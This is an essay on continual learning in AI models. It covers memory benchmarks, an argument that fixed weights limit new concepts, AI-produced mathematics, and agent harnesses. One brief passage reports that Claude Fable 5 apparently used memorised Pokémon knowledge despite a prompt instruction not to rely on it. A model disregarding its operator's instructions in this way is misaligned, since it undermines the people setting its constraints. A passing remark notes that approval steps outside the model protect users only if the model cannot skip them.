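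*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measured how success falls as jobs lengthen by giving small models chains of linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, Qwen3-8B completed 60% of one-step chains, 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. If every step had an independent 60% chance of success, the last three figures would be 22%, 8% and 0.6%. Presumably some chains were easy throughout and others hard throughout, so failures came in clusters. Compounding a single error rate over a long job can therefore be too pessimistic.

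Leading models can also complete jobs much longer than ten steps. By METR's strictest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours. If such a task involves 680 steps, about one a minute, the model leaves a fatal mistake in only about one step in 1,000. It does this partly by noticing and fixing its own errors, which a fixed pipeline can do only where its designers added a check.

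### Does experience help with the next task?

Most benchmarks wipe the system's memory between problems, so they can't detect learning. Continual Learning Bench instead runs each system twice through a sequence of related problems, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every problem. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

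A gain of 100% would mean that experience brought the system all the way to the maximum. The problems come from six fields, including software repair, poker and forecasting disease outbreaks, and experts checked that earlier problems in each sequence contain lessons for later ones. (It isn't the same as Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, which tests whether a model can learn from material in its context window.)

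| System | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
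| Notepad that the model rewrites, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats systems designed to manage memory. Full history did beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it with the same model. Mem0 is slightly ahead by this measure on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. A more capable model didn't necessarily learn more, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 19.5% from its full history.

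Full history's good results here aren't surprising, because the sequences contain only 12 to 120 problems. A long window can hold much of that record, and summarising helps little when everything fits. Nobody knows whether the ranking would hold over a year of work. Asawa raises this himself, noting that people go on to hundreds or thousands of problems. In November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, so it had no results for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

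How much notes help also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared task sequences designed so that earlier solutions could be reused with sequences that offered no such guarantee. On the sequences designed for reuse, performance varied with the kind of memory. On the others, and on tasks held back from the sequence, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. An accounts office, where the same suppliers send similar bills every month, is closer to the favourable case than a consultancy that takes on a new sort of client each time.

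Unrelated tasks most hurt methods that keep everything in one prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* took Qwen3-8B through tool use, then questions about company finances, then biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved the score on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A method that trained the weights, using the model's own previous version as a teacher, finished with all three scores at or above where they started. This is evidence for learning in the weights, but GEPA had only one set of instructions to carry forward. A system with a separate file for each subject wouldn't have had to overwrite its finance advice.

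The prompt methods also did badly on a subtler task, where separate files would help less. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, learning from one year of reports at a time. Each report contains only a faint signal. Training the weights towards the model's earlier outputs raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to about 62%, while the prompt methods got worse at predicting later years. GEPA had filled its instructions with generic advice about financial analysis. A pattern spread thinly over thousands of reports may be hard to describe in a note, even if each report can shift the weights a little.

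### Failures that weight updates would share

A model that kept its experience in its weights would avoid the growing amount of computation that attention needs and the limits of embeddings. Stale and conflicting knowledge would still be a problem, and may be a worse one with present methods.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on 20 facts one after another and then tested it on the first 19. Accuracy was 13%, 27% or 31%, depending on the training method. A notes file would keep all 20 facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that, across all the versions it trained, those that learned more new knowledge also forgot more of the old, though some still came out ahead overall.

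Weights are also harder to correct in one place without affecting the rest. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* updated its model with monthly changes to Wikipedia. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The self-taught weights, which had done so well on the sequence of subjects, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on the same unchanged facts. Reinforcement learning avoided this trade-off but did poorly on the share-price task because the rewards were so noisy. All these results come from one small model with its reasoning switched off, so they are a better guide to the kinds of failure to expect than to how large the failures would be in a leading model.

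*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares systems that retrieve new information with systems that train on it, using news events, software changes and users' personal histories. Its benchmark, ImprintBench, tests whether a system can repeat a new fact, replace an outdated belief, combine the fact with older knowledge, use it when the question only hints at it, and recognise what it doesn't know. Both kinds of system failed systematically, so problems with search alone don't explain why systems fail to recognise when a fact is relevant.

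Compounding error depends even less on where knowledge is stored. A model failed at the email chains even though its weights had been trained for them, and a person who made one uncorrected mistake in every 100 steps would do no better than a machine with the same error rate.

Updating a model's prompt and weights together may work better than updating either alone. In one comparison from *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 38.1%, or 39.3% with a prompt optimised afterwards. When the researchers updated the prompt and weights together, the model scored 43.1%. That model scored only 25.1% without its prompt, so some of the knowledge was apparently in the prompt rather than the weights.

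Newer models have most reduced the failures that depend on a model's judgement about its own notes. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic gave two models a notes file while they played the card game Slay the Spire, and the file improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Rising scores in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, where a model keeps only what it writes down, also suggest that newer models use better judgement about their notes. Progress is less clear on long sequences of office work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an October benchmark in which agents work alongside people using realistic files and software, still describes continual learning as a key challenge for current harnesses.

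## Can a model with fixed weights work with ideas absent from its training?

The haulage rule is new to the invoice assistant, but it uses familiar ideas. The model learned about lorries and purchase orders in training, so a short note can explain how this firm combines them. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in early 2026 that notes and long context stop working when the ideas are new. He thinks a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if training has put nearly all of them into its weights.

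His thought experiment uses linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers) and what they do to vectors (lists of numbers). Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training data, then train a model from scratch. They put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window, let it write out its reasoning, and ask it tricky questions that the books don't answer. To pass, the model has to make further progress on the subject.

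Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, while a student with the same books and a notepad would succeed after weeks or months. Her brain changes as she studies, so she comes to understand sentences that once meant nothing to her. He doesn't think the notepad matters much, because if she could send her finished notes back in time, her earlier self would still have to spend weeks learning.

He expects the same result if the context window also held the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped develop the subject in the nineteenth century. So he thinks no text would be enough, even one that included the kind of tacit details that the laser articles left out.

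If Byrnes is right, relying on in-context learning alone would limit what Amodei's "country of geniuses" could do. He imagines sealing such a country off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would emerge with entirely new sciences, but he thinks models with fixed weights would not, however long their context. He allows that models might match what the humans could do in one minute, because people don't form many new concepts in a minute either.

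### Layers and serial depth

The argument depends on how a language model reads. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it up through a stack of layers. At each layer, attention lets the token draw on what the layer below computed for it and for the tokens before it. If h(t, l) is the list of numbers for token t after layer l, then

h(t, l) = F(h(1, l − 1), …, h(t, l − 1))

where F is the operation that the fixed weights of layer l perform. The model uses the top layer's output for the last token to choose the next token, then starts again at the bottom with the token it chose.

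Within a single forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A model with 100 layers can work on every sentence of a textbook in parallel, but it can't do more than 100 steps that each depend on the previous one. This limit is called serial depth, and a longer context window doesn't raise it.

Linear algebra has to be learned in order. Understanding eigenvectors requires knowing how to multiply a vector by a matrix, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 10 layers to work out one unfamiliar concept from its definition. With 100 layers, it could work out a chain of ten new concepts but would have no layers left to use the tenth. A model that had seen matrices in training might recognise them in the first few layers and use the rest to work on the question.

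### Can written reasoning get round the limit?

One commenter replied that models don't have to do everything in one pass. When a model writes a token, a result from its top layer becomes input to its bottom layer. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore chain up to 1,000 passes, which is a large part of why written reasoning helps with hard problems. A model that had worked out what a matrix does could write a sentence explaining it. When the model read the sentence back, its early layers could form a rich representation of the idea at the final full stop, and later passes could use that representation.

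On this view, the stored activations in the KV cache can do the job of updated weights. When the model predicts the next token, it makes little difference whether a useful representation of "matrix" comes from the weights or the cache. The commenter agreed with Byrnes that the models of early 2026 would fail the experiment. But reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that its own early layers can use, for trying several analogies, and for noticing when an explanation hasn't helped. This process might be messy and very inefficient, as the human development of linear algebra was.

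Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain sentences like "a matrix is a linear transformation". The model's written reasoning only adds more text, in effect extending the textbook. On every pass, the model has to make sense of this extended textbook from the bottom layer up, using the same weights as before. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors, within a single pass, to a model that was never trained on linear algebra.

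Another commenter pointed to a narrower bottleneck. The only cached results an early layer can read come from early layers, so the deepest results from one pass reach the bottom of the next only through the choice of a token. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the top layer has thousands of numbers for every token. A model can spread an idea over many tokens, but only the parts it manages to put into words.

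An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. To check whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the model multiplies them and gets (3, 3), which is three times the original vector, so it is. Each step requires only copying a rule from the book and doing some arithmetic, so written reasoning should be enough. Byrnes accepts that a model can follow rules like this, and that with enough scratch paper it could even imitate any computer without understanding what the computer was doing.

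Finding something new is harder. The vector (1, −1) is also an eigenvector of this matrix, and it is at right angles to (1, 1). Any two eigenvectors of a matrix that is symmetric about its diagonal are at right angles if the matrix stretches them by different amounts. A student might notice this after twenty exercises, and so might a model with twenty worked exercises in its context, since it knows about right angles from geometry. The model needs only enough linear algebra in each pass to write a useful next line, though Byrnes may be right that no text would make the whole subject easy to absorb in one pass. Nobody knows how much of mathematical discovery can be divided into steps that small.

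A change in design might relax the limit. One commenter asked what would happen if the first layer could directly read the final layer's results for the previous token, without putting them into words. The weights would then act as a rule for learning, and the activations would hold what the model had learned. Byrnes agrees that a network with a large enough running memory could do this in principle, but he doubts that training would ever produce one or that it would be affordable to run.

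The first commenter also argues, more practically, that automating AI research may not require mastering a subject as deep as linear algebra, even if fixed weights can't do that. Models already learn the well-developed concepts of computer science, statistics and machine learning in training, and much of the remaining work may consist of applying them. Byrnes's limit would then be real but might not matter until AI had automated most AI research, and the systems that research produced might not share the limit.

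### Tests of learning in context

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, and it would be hard to run well. Statistics, quantum physics, computer graphics and machine learning all use matrices, so the developers would have to remove much of modern science and then pay to train a large model on what was left. If the model failed, the cause might be the missing science rather than the fixed weights. Training only on texts from before the 1850s would remove the subject more cleanly, but it would leave far less text than a leading model needs, so the result might show only that the model was weak.

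In the easier tests, models learn something new in context, but it is usually made of familiar parts. In the experiments by Behrouz and colleagues, models learned some Manchu and Kalamang from lessons in the context window. A new language mostly gives new names to ideas the model already has. ARC-AGI-3's games are unfamiliar too, but ARC Prize built them from basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Success on these tasks is good evidence that models with fixed weights can handle new combinations of familiar ideas, which Byrnes doesn't deny.

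Byrnes made a more general argument that researchers can test with fewer resources. In his example, a program learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds of play. A network similar to a language model is trained on the whole process to predict the program's next move. If developers then freeze the network's weights and have it continue playing, Byrnes expects it to copy the moves it has seen but not to keep improving past the point where the program stopped. To keep improving, the network would have to reproduce with its activations alone what the program did by changing its weights over a million steps. By the same reasoning, Byrnes argues that a model may imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an area of mathematics, but not the process that would take Joe through years of building a field that doesn't exist yet.

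Several research groups have trained networks on the learning histories of other programs, hoping the networks would learn how to learn. A commenter defended one of these studies with a graph in which the network seemed to outperform the program it was trained on. Byrnes replied that the network had probably also seen later stages of that program's training, which the graph didn't show. He compared it to watching a friend take twenty attempts to beat an opponent in a game, then copying the winning strategy and succeeding on the second try. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph but still thought a different result in the study might show real learning on new tasks.

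He also described a system that trained on large numbers of automatically generated tasks and then adapted to quite different ones with its weights fixed. This is better evidence of a general ability to learn in context, although the system didn't beat good programs trained in the ordinary way for each task. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully through step 100. That strategy needs only a count and an average for each machine, so the network didn't have to build new concepts on top of earlier ones.

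Byrnes suggested a simple test that would be more informative than any of these. Researchers would cut off the student's training data while the teacher was still improving, then see whether the student went on to discover strategies that neither had yet used. The published studies include no such result, which he takes as a sign that the method doesn't work. This is some evidence for his view, but the studies used small networks, so they can't establish what a leading model could do after long reinforcement learning.

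### A flood of solved problems

Mathematics provides much more evidence about leading models, but it is a less direct test because they were trained on past mathematics. Byrnes wrote in early 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, hadn't produced useful new conceptual frames. Most of the major results have come since then.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By this count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than the total from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. Problems on such a list have usually attracted many experts, so a routine application of a well-known method would probably have solved them already.

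The pace changed so quickly that careful assessments soon became outdated. In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because at their speed they would then have produced many more results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Of the problems, 42% had a complete computer-checked proof.

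Gowers also noticed that the most famous results up to August were nearly all counterexamples. A model could find a counterexample by trying a vast number of known constructions, with no new understanding of the subject. Gowers already had doubts about this explanation, since models could also prove difficult theorems and it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. The later results give it little support. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, and in djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

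OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced reportable results on roughly 9% of them. The rest may include problems that need a new idea, or only ones that need more time. Most of the published results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation.

### New concepts or new combinations?

The most discussed of the October papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, a quantity called the real part equals 1/2 for all the zeros that matter. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, when earlier work had excluded only a narrowing region at the edge of the possible range. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the hypothesis. Yet the paper presents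 its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. It also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers that survive a series of exclusions.

Roman Sauer recognised his own work in two of the other solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The model used this trick, and two papers that relied on it, to solve problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". The model applied existing ingredients in surprising places.

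Other mathematicians describe a similar strength. In *Mathematicians*, the topologist Michael Freedman (2026) writes that talking to the models shows how much existing mathematics one could apply to a problem. He advises people to leave the loose ends to AI and concentrate on the largest questions. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) regards a good idea from a language model as a source of communal pride for mathematicians. In support, he points out that Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his fluid-flow result.

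The results can still be original by human standards. Sauer begins with the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If most good research is finding where a known idea fits, a system that knows every field has a large advantage, and Byrnes's limit applies only to a small part of the work.

That part may still be important. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes what he considers his second-best theorem. Its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminary definitions are right, and the preliminaries are easier still. The achievement was presumably seeing that these definitions were worth having. A list of solved problems can't measure this well, because somebody else chose the problem and stated it in existing terms. In the Proofs and Prompts collection, Nicholas Williams makes the related point that mathematicians also have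 to work out what the good conjectures should be.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Buckmaster's collaborator Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude completed in November, is hard to use as evidence for either view. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes its checked form as 17 million lines of code that no human has read through, and quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof may contain a new concept that mathematicians will teach for centuries, or it may combine old ones at a length no person could manage. Alpöge's contribution also complicates the question, because he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, which suggests that he played a larger part earlier. In *Initial Thoughts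 on RH*, Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's record reflects his skill with AI and how much his access to better models and more computation.

Some of the shorter papers are also hard to assess because they are hard to understand. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a story from Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call automated proof a dead end, because a theorem becomes shared knowledge only when people criticise, simplify and use it. They may be right about what mathematicians need, but a model may still have had a new idea even if nobody has understood its proof. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, distinguishes a result's first proof from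 its "right proof", which usually comes later. New concepts often become visible only at that stage, so it may have been too early to see them in the October papers, which were two months old in early December.

The results count against the strongest version of Byrnes's claim, that models fail badly when their context holds many interrelated concepts that were absent from training. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, and its later arguments rely on results from earlier ones. A defender of Byrnes could answer that each new lemma is stated in familiar terms, so a pass never has to work through many layers of new concepts. Researchers could investigate this using computer-checked proofs, because the code records which definitions depend on which others. They could count the layers of new definitions, though some layers would be bookkeeping.

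Byrnes also objected to treating AI mathematics with a proof checker as equivalent to human progress, since people did mathematics for thousands of years without one. A checker detects when a line of reasoning has failed, so the model can try many bad ideas and still succeed. A model inventing concepts in economics or biology would get much slower and less reliable corrections.

### Did the weights change during the search?

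If a system trains itself while working on a problem, its success is not evidence about the limits of fixed weights. AlphaProof did this during the 2024 Olympiad by generating variations of each problem and training on its attempts at them until it found a solution.

Other systems appear to have kept their weights fixed. Star Fleet Math, a program by the developer Colin Snyder, runs up to 20 copies of GPT-5.6, each on its own problem. It saves every lemma that Lean has checked in a graph outside the model, which later attempts can search and build on. It lists solutions to 27 Erdős problems, including a theorem about writing large numbers as sums of products of powers of three given numbers. Earlier methods worked only for particular triples, and the new proof covers all of them. The program has so far solved none of the problems in its harder collections, which contain 14 FrontierMath problems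 and six Millennium problems. So knowledge can accumulate in a store of lemmas without any training, at least at the level of Erdős problems.

OpenAI's October results probably also belong in this group, since most came from a few hours of ordinary computation per problem. It is harder to be sure because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems. The zeta function result came from a different procedure. It is even less clear whether the Riemann proof belongs, because Alpöge used internal Claude models, which a company can retrain at any time.

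The new results also make an easier version of Byrnes's experiment possible. A model whose training ended before October wasn't trained on the new sieve, just as his imagined model wasn't trained on matrices. Researchers could put the 199-page paper in the older model's context and ask for further results. At least four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the theorem, but one can use a theorem after reading only its statement. A better test would be to ask the older model to adapt the sieve to a problem where it doesn't work as written, then compare its answers with those of a newer model trained on the paper. Success wouldn't refute Byrnes, because one new tool is much less than all of linear algebra. But if the older model failed where the newer one succeeded, that would be the first direct evidence for his argument.

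## Do workarounds later become native capabilities?

A model that finished training before October can use the new sieve only by reading about it in its context window, but later models will probably have it in their weights. Some ways of working have already moved in the same direction. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best and most general harness ideas will pass from independent researchers to developers' own harnesses, and then into the models. If so, a workaround is often an early form of the native capability, and its success suggests that the native version is coming.

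### From a prompt to a reasoning model

In 2022 researchers found that a language model reasoned better if the prompt got it to write out its steps before answering. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, was a workaround because the user supplied the instruction or worked examples and the model's weights stayed the same. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI developed the idea internally under the names Q* and Strawberry and released it as a model called o1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length without any special prompt. The model came out in September 2024, between two and three years after researchers found the prompting technique.

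Training taught the models to reason in writing, but they depended on it. As of March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on the original ARC puzzles if they couldn't do so first. Compaction has gone much the same way, since OpenAI now trains its models to work with it. If continual learning follows this pattern, models will become very good at keeping notes but will still need them.

### Pokémon with fewer and fewer aids

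The early Pokémon games and their remakes take a person about 25 hours to finish. The player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles and wins eight badges before facing the final opponents. On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. The model finished on 2 May after 813 hours, according to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Zhang was still changing the harness during that run. A second run, with the finished harness and a slightly newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours.

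Gemini 2.5 Pro relied heavily on its harness to beat Pokémon Blue. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* lists the aids it was given, which included a grid drawn over the screen, the character's position and other data from the game's memory, and a text map of the areas explored so far. Gemini could also hand problems to two other copies of itself, a Pathfinder and a Boulder Puzzle Strategist. According to the stream's own description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the Strategist was for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game. The Strategist is a task-specific aid in the strict sense, because it depends on a person's knowledge of what is in that cave.

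Claude models had been playing Pokémon Red with a weaker harness and getting stuck. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes how Opus 4.5 spent weeks in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road much faster, then stayed there for months because it didn't recognise the switches that the boulders had to cover. For Opus 4.7, the developer added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, but the model saw the switches without zooming, and it finished the game in May 2026. Earlier changes had removed some aids, including a second Claude that criticised the first one's play. By then Gemini had also won again without the ready-made map and helpers, though it could write its own route-finding programs.

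In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness. So about 13 months after Gemini's first win, models no longer needed most of what Zhang had built.

It is less clear what replaced it. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze gave Fable 5 a Chinese translation of FireRed and a very simple harness. The model won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. But its notes mentioned an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game introduced it, despite an instruction in the prompt not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. In the same harness, Fable 5 tried Pokémon Crystal, which it seemed to remember in less detail, and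 failed three times to cross an early route.

With so few runs, the contrast between the games could partly be luck, but a memorized walkthrough may also have partly substituted for Zhang's map. That knowledge would be native in the sense that it is stored in the weights, but it wouldn't help in a game that nobody has written about. Memory can't account for all the progress, because the earlier models were trained on the walkthroughs too. The later models also had better vision and were more persistent.

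The models outgrew their aids to sight and navigation, but kept their aid to memory throughout. A whole playthrough doesn't fit in a context window, so qingze infers that Anthropic's run must also have used summaries or notes, although Anthropic hasn't published its harness. The models did get much better at writing notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town and had 31 files, two of them with nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files in folders, one of them a list of lessons from its own failures. Anyone forecasting continual learning should probably give this improvement in note-taking more weight than the fact that the models no longer needed maps.

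### The bitter lesson

General methods were outperforming hand-built aids long before language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a system, and this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Eventually someone does far better with search or learning, which can use more computation as it gets cheaper.

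His main examples are games, speech and vision. Many chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go took another 20 years, and the winning method combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

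The Boulder Puzzle Strategist fits this pattern well, but the consultant's invoice pipeline fits it only in part. Sutton's argument concerns knowledge that a system could discover for itself with enough computation. Computation alone would not reveal that invoices from the Leeds office go to the finance director in the last week of a quarter. A better model might replace the consultant who interviews the clerks, but it would still need to get the rule from the clerks or their records.

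The argument also supports general methods over built-in knowledge, which isn't the same as supporting weights over outside software. The search that beat Kasparov was ordinary program code. A general-purpose harness that lets a model keep notes could therefore be one of the general methods that prevail. The lesson also gives no timetable, and the 20-year gap between chess and Go is little help in forecasting the next three years.

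### Training a harness into the weights

Developers can also deliberately train a model to do what a harness previously helped it do. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) first automatically improved a harness for each of three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, completing tasks across several simulated apps, and predicting which chemicals would react to form a given molecule. A supervising model then watched another model work in a minimal harness. Whenever the working model proposed a poor action, the supervisor used the improved harness's guidance to correct it before it took effect. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on records of the corrected work, then removed both the supervisor and the improved harness.

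Training raised the small model's average success rate from 23.3% to 44.3%. The untrained model had reached 41.7% with the improved harness attached. The trained model also used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task, because it no longer had to read the harness's instructions or make the extra calls.

This is good evidence that the benefit of a harness can remain after the harness is removed. The test problems were new, but they came from the same three benchmarks as the training problems, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better at other kinds of work. Like the invoice adapter, the gain is native by location but still fairly task-specific. Ye and colleagues also cite a study of coding agents in which training with feedback from several harnesses didn't help the model in an unfamiliar, minimal harness.

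### Aids that are better outside

Some workarounds will probably never become native capabilities, because they work better outside the model's weights. GPT-5 could do basic arithmetic without tools, but a calculator uses less compute and doesn't make mistakes. A database can add this morning's invoices, hide salaries from people who shouldn't see them, and record who changed what. All of this would be hard to do with weights, even in a model that learned continually.

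A proof checker is useful because it is separate from whoever wrote the proof. In an announcement quoted by Willison, Alpöge says that he and Claude had also formalised the arguments in his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have relied on a 250,000-page proof that only its makers had checked. As models write longer proofs, people need the checker more. Security is a similar reason to keep some controls outside the model. A harness can make the invoice assistant wait for a person's approval before it sends a large payment, but this protects the firm only if the model can't skip the step.

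Harnesses can also change without getting smaller. An engineer at Anthropic built one for writing complete applications. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, so the harness regularly cleared the window and started a new session from a handoff note. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, he also removed the rule that divided the work into short sprints.

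He kept a planner, which expanded a one-line request into a full specification, and an evaluator, which clicked through the finished program looking for faults. In a four-hour, $124 run that produced a music editor, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing. The evaluator had become a waste of money on jobs the newer model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones, and people tend to give better models harder jobs. He concluded that as models improve, the space of interesting harnesses "doesn't shrink" but moves.

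An aid can even become more valuable with a better model. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Someone who had tested only Sonnet might have concluded that compaction was useless.

### Harnesses that models build

Hand-built aids could also disappear if models build their own. Zhang, who had made Gemini's Pokémon harness by hand, later helped to develop Continual Harness, in which the model starts with no memories, ready-made tools or strategies. As Karten explains in *Continual Harness*, the model can edit its own instructions, its memories, a library of saved programs, and a set of helpers for particular jobs while it plays. From time to time, a separate model call rereads the record of play and revises all four, without restarting the game. Each memory has a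 confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something the model has confirmed repeatedly.

On ARC-AGI-3's public games, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.54% with Continual Harness and cost $774 to run. With Hermes, another harness that can save skills, the same model scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. It finished more levels with Hermes, 70 compared with 64, but needed far more moves. With Hermes, the model kept writing useful programs and discarding them, whereas 62% of all moves in Continual Harness came from saved programs.

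The comparison has some weaknesses. Karten's team ran each game only once and let Hermes continue long after Continual Harness would have had to stop, which must account for some of the difference in cost. It can't account for much of the difference in score, since very slow wins earn almost nothing. Also, although the model built the contents of Continual Harness, people designed the harness itself and tuned it a little for these games, for instance by triggering a revision after every lost game and every new level.

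Tools made by people can even make a model perform worse. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs took first place in the June stage of the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a small model that writes Python, and found that such tools made the model worse and that letting it improvise worked better. The third-place entry had a framework for generating and comparing several possible moves, but its best run had all of it switched off. These are contestants' observations, not controlled experiments, and the second-place entry did well with hand-written rules about which shapes to click. Perhaps a tool is most likely to hurt when it pushes a model away from a method it already handles well, such as programming.

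Models may also be better than people at identifying what they need from a harness. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models improved their own harnesses from the same minimal starting point and ended up with different ones. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of such systems, notes that a capable coding model can diagnose and patch its own harness, while a small or specialised one needs another model to do it. In that case, credit for the harness belongs to the model that wrote it.

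Self-revision brings back the familiar problem of forgetting. Opus 4.6 once wrote a note on what the switches in Pokémon looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats this kind of loss as forgetting that can happen while the weights stay fixed. Its method applies a proposed change to the harness only after checking that the change improves the current work and that tasks which used to succeed still do.

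### Does a self-built harness count as native?

A harness that a model builds for itself is a task-specific aid outside the weights, but no person built it. If a forecast depends on how much human work each new task needs, the ability to build a harness can count as native even though the harness doesn't.

For the invoice job, such an assistant would interview the clerks, write the table of rules and program the checks. It would then do the same for travel claims. Each pipeline would be as narrow as the consultant's, but the firm would no longer need the consultant, and progress across the economy would no longer depend on the number of consultants. GPT-6 Astra did something similar on a small scale when it wrote its own tools for ARC-AGI-3's games.

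*AutoHarness* (2026) shows that a general ability can produce a narrow tool. In one version of its method, model-written code played the games by itself. On the number puzzle 2048, the code scored 0.912, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort scored 0.745. On a slot-machine game, the code scored 0.459 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.000. A program for 2048 is useless for anything else, so it deserves no credit for generality, though the model deserves some if it can write a new program for the next game.

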